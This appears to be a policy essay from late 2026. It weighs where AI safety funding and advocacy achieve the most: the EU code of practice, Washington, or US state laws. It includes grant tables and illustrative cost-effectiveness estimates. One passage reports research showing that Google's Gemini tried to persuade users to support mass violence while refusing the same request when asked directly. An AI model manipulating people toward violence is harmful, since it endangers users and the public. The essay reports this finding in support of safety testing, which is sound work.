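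Staffing has grown since then, as 12 to 25 full-time equivalents probably worked on the code, but experienced people are still scarce. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, an appeal for help starting a local group, Gergő claimed that a lack of senior talent was holding back both the safety community and the AI Office. Transformer found that the AI Office had €46.5 million in funding, while the British institute had started with £100 million, and that at least two AI Office staff had left for the institute in 2025.

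No prominent advocate or funder seems to have published the argument that people should leave Washington because the federal government had stopped listening, though it would also have been a reasonable argument in early 2025. The published advice favored continued work in Washington. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration* recommended proposals that fit American security and economic interests. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published shortly after the 2024 election, disputed the view that Trump's victory was a disaster for AI safety.

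Those who advised staying look fairly prescient now. Founders Pledge concluded from the June 2026 order that sufficiently capable models force a government to respond "whatever the politics", but that it may or may not respond adequately.

Some American groups do value European enforcement. In EPIC's *Joint call* (2026), published in April, US civil society organisations asked the EU to hold firm against their own government. They argued that the EU's attempts to simplify its digital rules had not appeased the Trump administration and had given critics new arguments. But they were defending data protection and digital rights laws in general, and did not propose moving AI specialists to Brussels.

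### The case against

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the most developed case against devoting more of the field's policy capacity to Europe. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks safety groups should stop trying to use Europe and other "middle powers" to influence how American companies build AI. He calls the safety chapter a very effective tool for applying the Act, but expects that whenever a rule becomes too burdensome, a leading developer will get the US government to help it avoid complying. Serious enforcement seems unrealistic to him, even under a Democratic president, because European leaders fear retaliation.

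Events have only partly supported this. The Commission published the code less than three months after news of the US letter, and in December 2026 it was preparing to investigate two leading American companies. But it has not yet fined an AI company under these rules, and it would take a large fine to test Leicht's prediction.

Leicht also doubts that the code's gains over California's SB 53 were worth the effort. This comparison relies on hindsight, because Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the day before drafting began and nobody could assume then that a weaker bill would become law a year later. Leicht's point is stronger for decisions made after SB 53 passed, though the code still requires outside evaluation and risk tiers that the Californian law does not.

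Working on EU policy may also hurt American safety advocates in Washington. Leicht reports that they often have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European ideas, and that a "European-style" label hurts them. One of the groups that worked on the code signed the September letter to the Senate, which didn't mention the EU. Leaving the EU out would make sense if the label is as damaging as Leicht believes, but another possible reason is that senators respond better to American examples.

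Leicht thinks European groups could instead help their governments with problems those governments can solve themselves, such as defending against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and planning for the economic damage if AI moves income from European workers to American companies. Specialists could then stop working on the rules for advanced models without leaving Europe. Leicht thinks there are too few people and too little money to do both kinds of work, and that campaigning for regulation makes a group less credible on other subjects.

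Older objections concern geography. The 2022 post listed several, without endorsing them: only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, European rules might slow American companies more than Chinese ones, and the EU would have almost no influence if AGI came from military or national security research. It also listed the objection that new legislation would have little effect if AGI arrived within about five years. The author disagreed with two of the objections. The national security argument is stronger now that the June 2026 order has given the National Security Agency the central role in testing.

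Policy skills and contacts probably transfer poorly between capitals, although this argument has no obvious advocate. According to the 2022 post, influence takes several years to build and EU citizens have difficulty getting influential positions in the US. An American who knows Senate staff would have the same difficulty in Brussels. This counts against moving experienced people in either direction, but much less against hiring newcomers where they already have the right to work.

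### Technical research as the alternative

Some of this money could have gone to technical AI safety research. The 2022 post includes the argument that a given reduction in risk might cost less through research than policy, partly because nobody knew with confidence what to recommend to lawmakers. No one seems to have argued publicly that the code's budget in particular should have gone to research.

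That budget would have added very little to funding for technical AI safety research. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a description of a fellowship with the team. The advocates probably spent €2.5 million on the code, which is about $2.7 million, or 1.8% of the team's grants. If the best projects get funded first, the next 1.8% would go to projects near the bottom of the list. A few specialists in Brussels probably had a better opportunity than that, unless research was still short of money after the $150 million.

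Research can also change what companies do without any law. FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. No one has yet traced as clear an effect on a model to the code. The choice between research and policy is also partly false, because FAR.AI is now developing tests of the same kind for the AI Office.

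### Where the grants went

Funders do not appear to have moved much money from the US to Europe after January 2025. The largest published grant of that period went to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It received $11.5 million over two years in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025).

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
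|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | April 2025 | General support |
| GovAI | $2.8 million | June 2025 | Research and training |
| Talos Network | $1.5 million in two grants | After July 2024 | European AI policy careers |
| FAR.AI and Apart Research | $0.7 million | First half of 2026 | Manipulation tests for the AI Office |
| Talos Network, from the Future of Life Institute | $0.1 million | Published July 2026 | European AI policy careers |

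The three entries that are clearly for Europe add up to about $2.3 million, one fifth of the $11.5 million granted to the American institute. The GovAI grant is not counted for either region because Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025) names no region for the research and training it supports. The American institute's work includes international governance, so part of its grant may have been useful in Europe.

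The five-to-one ratio exaggerates any deliberate preference for the US. The same funder had supported the institute in 2024, so the grant may reflect an existing relationship more than a response to Trump. Funders also give to European groups that don't appear in the table. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving seems to have published a breakdown by region or explained how it chose between regions.

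The Centre for Future Generations, the largest Brussels group, was not using new money to expand either. It had income of €5.58 million in 2025, covered the other €1.70 million of its spending from reserves, and planned to stay at its present size. Talos Network set a budget of €2.5 million for 2026 and expected about 80% of it to come from previous donors.

Coefficient Giving expected its total giving for AI governance to keep growing in 2026. But in January it closed its open call for proposals and moved staff towards finding and filling gaps themselves, which may favour groups the American funder already knows.

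Founders Pledge made enforcement in Europe a priority. Its five grants in the first half of 2026 totalled about $1.16 million, and two grants for manipulation tests made up 60% of that. The other three were $301,600 for coordination among about 130 organisations, $100,000 to defend Britain's AI safety institutions, and $63,000 for a common format for test results.

### A comparison from early 2025

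The five links between spending and safety can be written as a formula:

expected return = credit share × chance that conduct changes × reach × value at stake ÷ cost

Suppose a funder in February 2025 could spend €2.5 million, about what the advocates spent on the code, on work in Europe, on US federal law or on US state laws. In this illustration, the safety chapter is worth 100 points if every leading company follows it fully. A strong federal law is worth 200 because it could govern a model before anyone sells it. State laws are worth 50 because they mostly require companies to publish and report. The figures for Europe's credit share and reach come from the earlier estimates, and all the others are assumptions. Each cell gives a central value, with the range in brackets.

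| | Europe | Washington | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit share | 12% (5–30%) | 3% (1–10%) | 12% (5–30%) |
| Chance that conduct changes | 20% (5–40%) | 2% (0.5–10%) | 8% (3–20%) |
| Reach | 70% (45–85%) | 95% (90–100%) | 90% (80–95%) |
| Value at stake, in points | 100 | 200 (100–300) | 50 (30–80) |
| Points per €1 million | 0.67 (0.05–4.1) | 0.05 (0.002–1.2) | 0.17 (0.01–1.8) |

The second row multiplies the chance of getting binding rules by the share of relevant practices that companies would then change. For Europe, this is an 80% chance that the code survives US pressure times 25%. For Washington, it is a 5% chance of a binding law times 40%, and for the states, a 40% chance times 20%.

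On the central estimates, Europe's return is four times that of the states and about 15 times that of Washington. The ranges overlap a great deal, so optimistic assumptions about the states and pessimistic ones about Europe could easily reverse their order.

To prefer Washington over Europe with the other central values unchanged, the funder would have had to put the chance of a binding federal law at 74%. Few people thought it was that high in February 2025. If advocates could have earned the same 12% credit share in Washington as in Brussels, a chance of 18% would have been enough. That is still high given that the president had just revoked the previous order, but it is not absurd. The required chance therefore depends heavily on whether a small group can stand out among Washington's lobbyists.

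These figures are averages for the whole investment, but a funder deciding in February 2025 needed to know what additional money would achieve. The drafters had already published two drafts and would take comments on only one more. A new team would have had only weeks to learn the text and meet the chairs. If each euro spent on that team achieved a quarter of the average, the return would be 0.17 points per €1 million, the same as the average for the states. Newcomers to a state campaign would also have fallen short of the average, but they would have had more time before the legislature voted.

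The US reversal was a weak reason to send more people to the drafting, but a better one to hire and train people for the enforcement phase. Enforcement was 18 months away, and contacts made in 2025 would still be useful then.

Europe's lead is smaller in hindsight. Companies seem to have changed about 10% of the relevant practices in response to the code in its first year, half what the table assumes, so Europe's return falls to 0.34. California and New York did pass laws, and if companies changed 10% of their practices in response to those too, the return for the states rises to 0.22. The states' return would be higher than Europe's if advocates deserved more than 19% of the credit for the state laws, which is plausible, since advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and nobody had drafted it for them. This doesn't make the decision to work on the code a mistake, because a funder in early 2025 could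 not have known how either effort would turn out.

### The next million euros in December 2026

On central values, Europe and Washington now look about equally good places to spend an extra €1 million from today. The inputs are again illustrative. The credit share is lower in all three places because it now counts only what the extra money would add.

| | Europe | Washington | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
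| Credit share from an extra €1 million | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of strong enforcement, or of a new law | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Further change in conduct if it happens | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Reach | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Value at stake, in points | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Points | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Whether policy work has a higher return in Washington or Europe depends on the chance that Trump signs a strong law. Washington's return is higher if that chance exceeds 28%. It is about 0.10 at a 10% chance and 0.57, twice Europe's, at 60%. Hashim thinks Republican losses and softer opposition from the companies could lead Trump to sign something that would have been unthinkable a year ago, but warns that nothing with Trump is certain. Anyone convinced by the optimistic part of that view should probably place the next specialist in Washington.

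The equivalent input for Europe is the chance that the Commission enforces the rules against an American company despite trade pressure. If that chance is below 44%, Europe ranks below Washington, and if it is below 25%, Europe ranks below the states as well. Someone who fully accepts Leicht's view should therefore prefer the states even without a federal law. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic should make that chance much easier to estimate within a year or so.

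Timing favours Europe because the Commission already has its powers, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If developments in that time halve the law's value, the return on policy work in Washington falls from 0.24 to 0.12.

The kind of work funders pay for may matter as much as where they fund it. The AI Office needs evaluators and usable tests more than further position papers, and the Commission pays the salaries of the people it hires. The AI Office's whole safety unit has over 40 staff, according to Agence Europe, while €1 million would pay for 50 six-month junior placements through Talos. No host could make good use of that many juniors, so the benefit of each extra placement would fall quickly after the first few. A handful of senior placements, or one good test for manipulation, would probably achieve more.

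Policy work in Brussels and policy work in Washington are also partial substitutes. If Congress passes a strong law, companies will already be doing much of what the code requires, so extra work in Brussels will add less. If Trump vetoes the law, the EU will still be the only government with the legal power to order one of these models off its market. A funder who cannot predict which will happen has good reason to hire new people in Washington while Congress is still writing the text, and to keep the existing European specialists where they are because their contacts would take years to replace.
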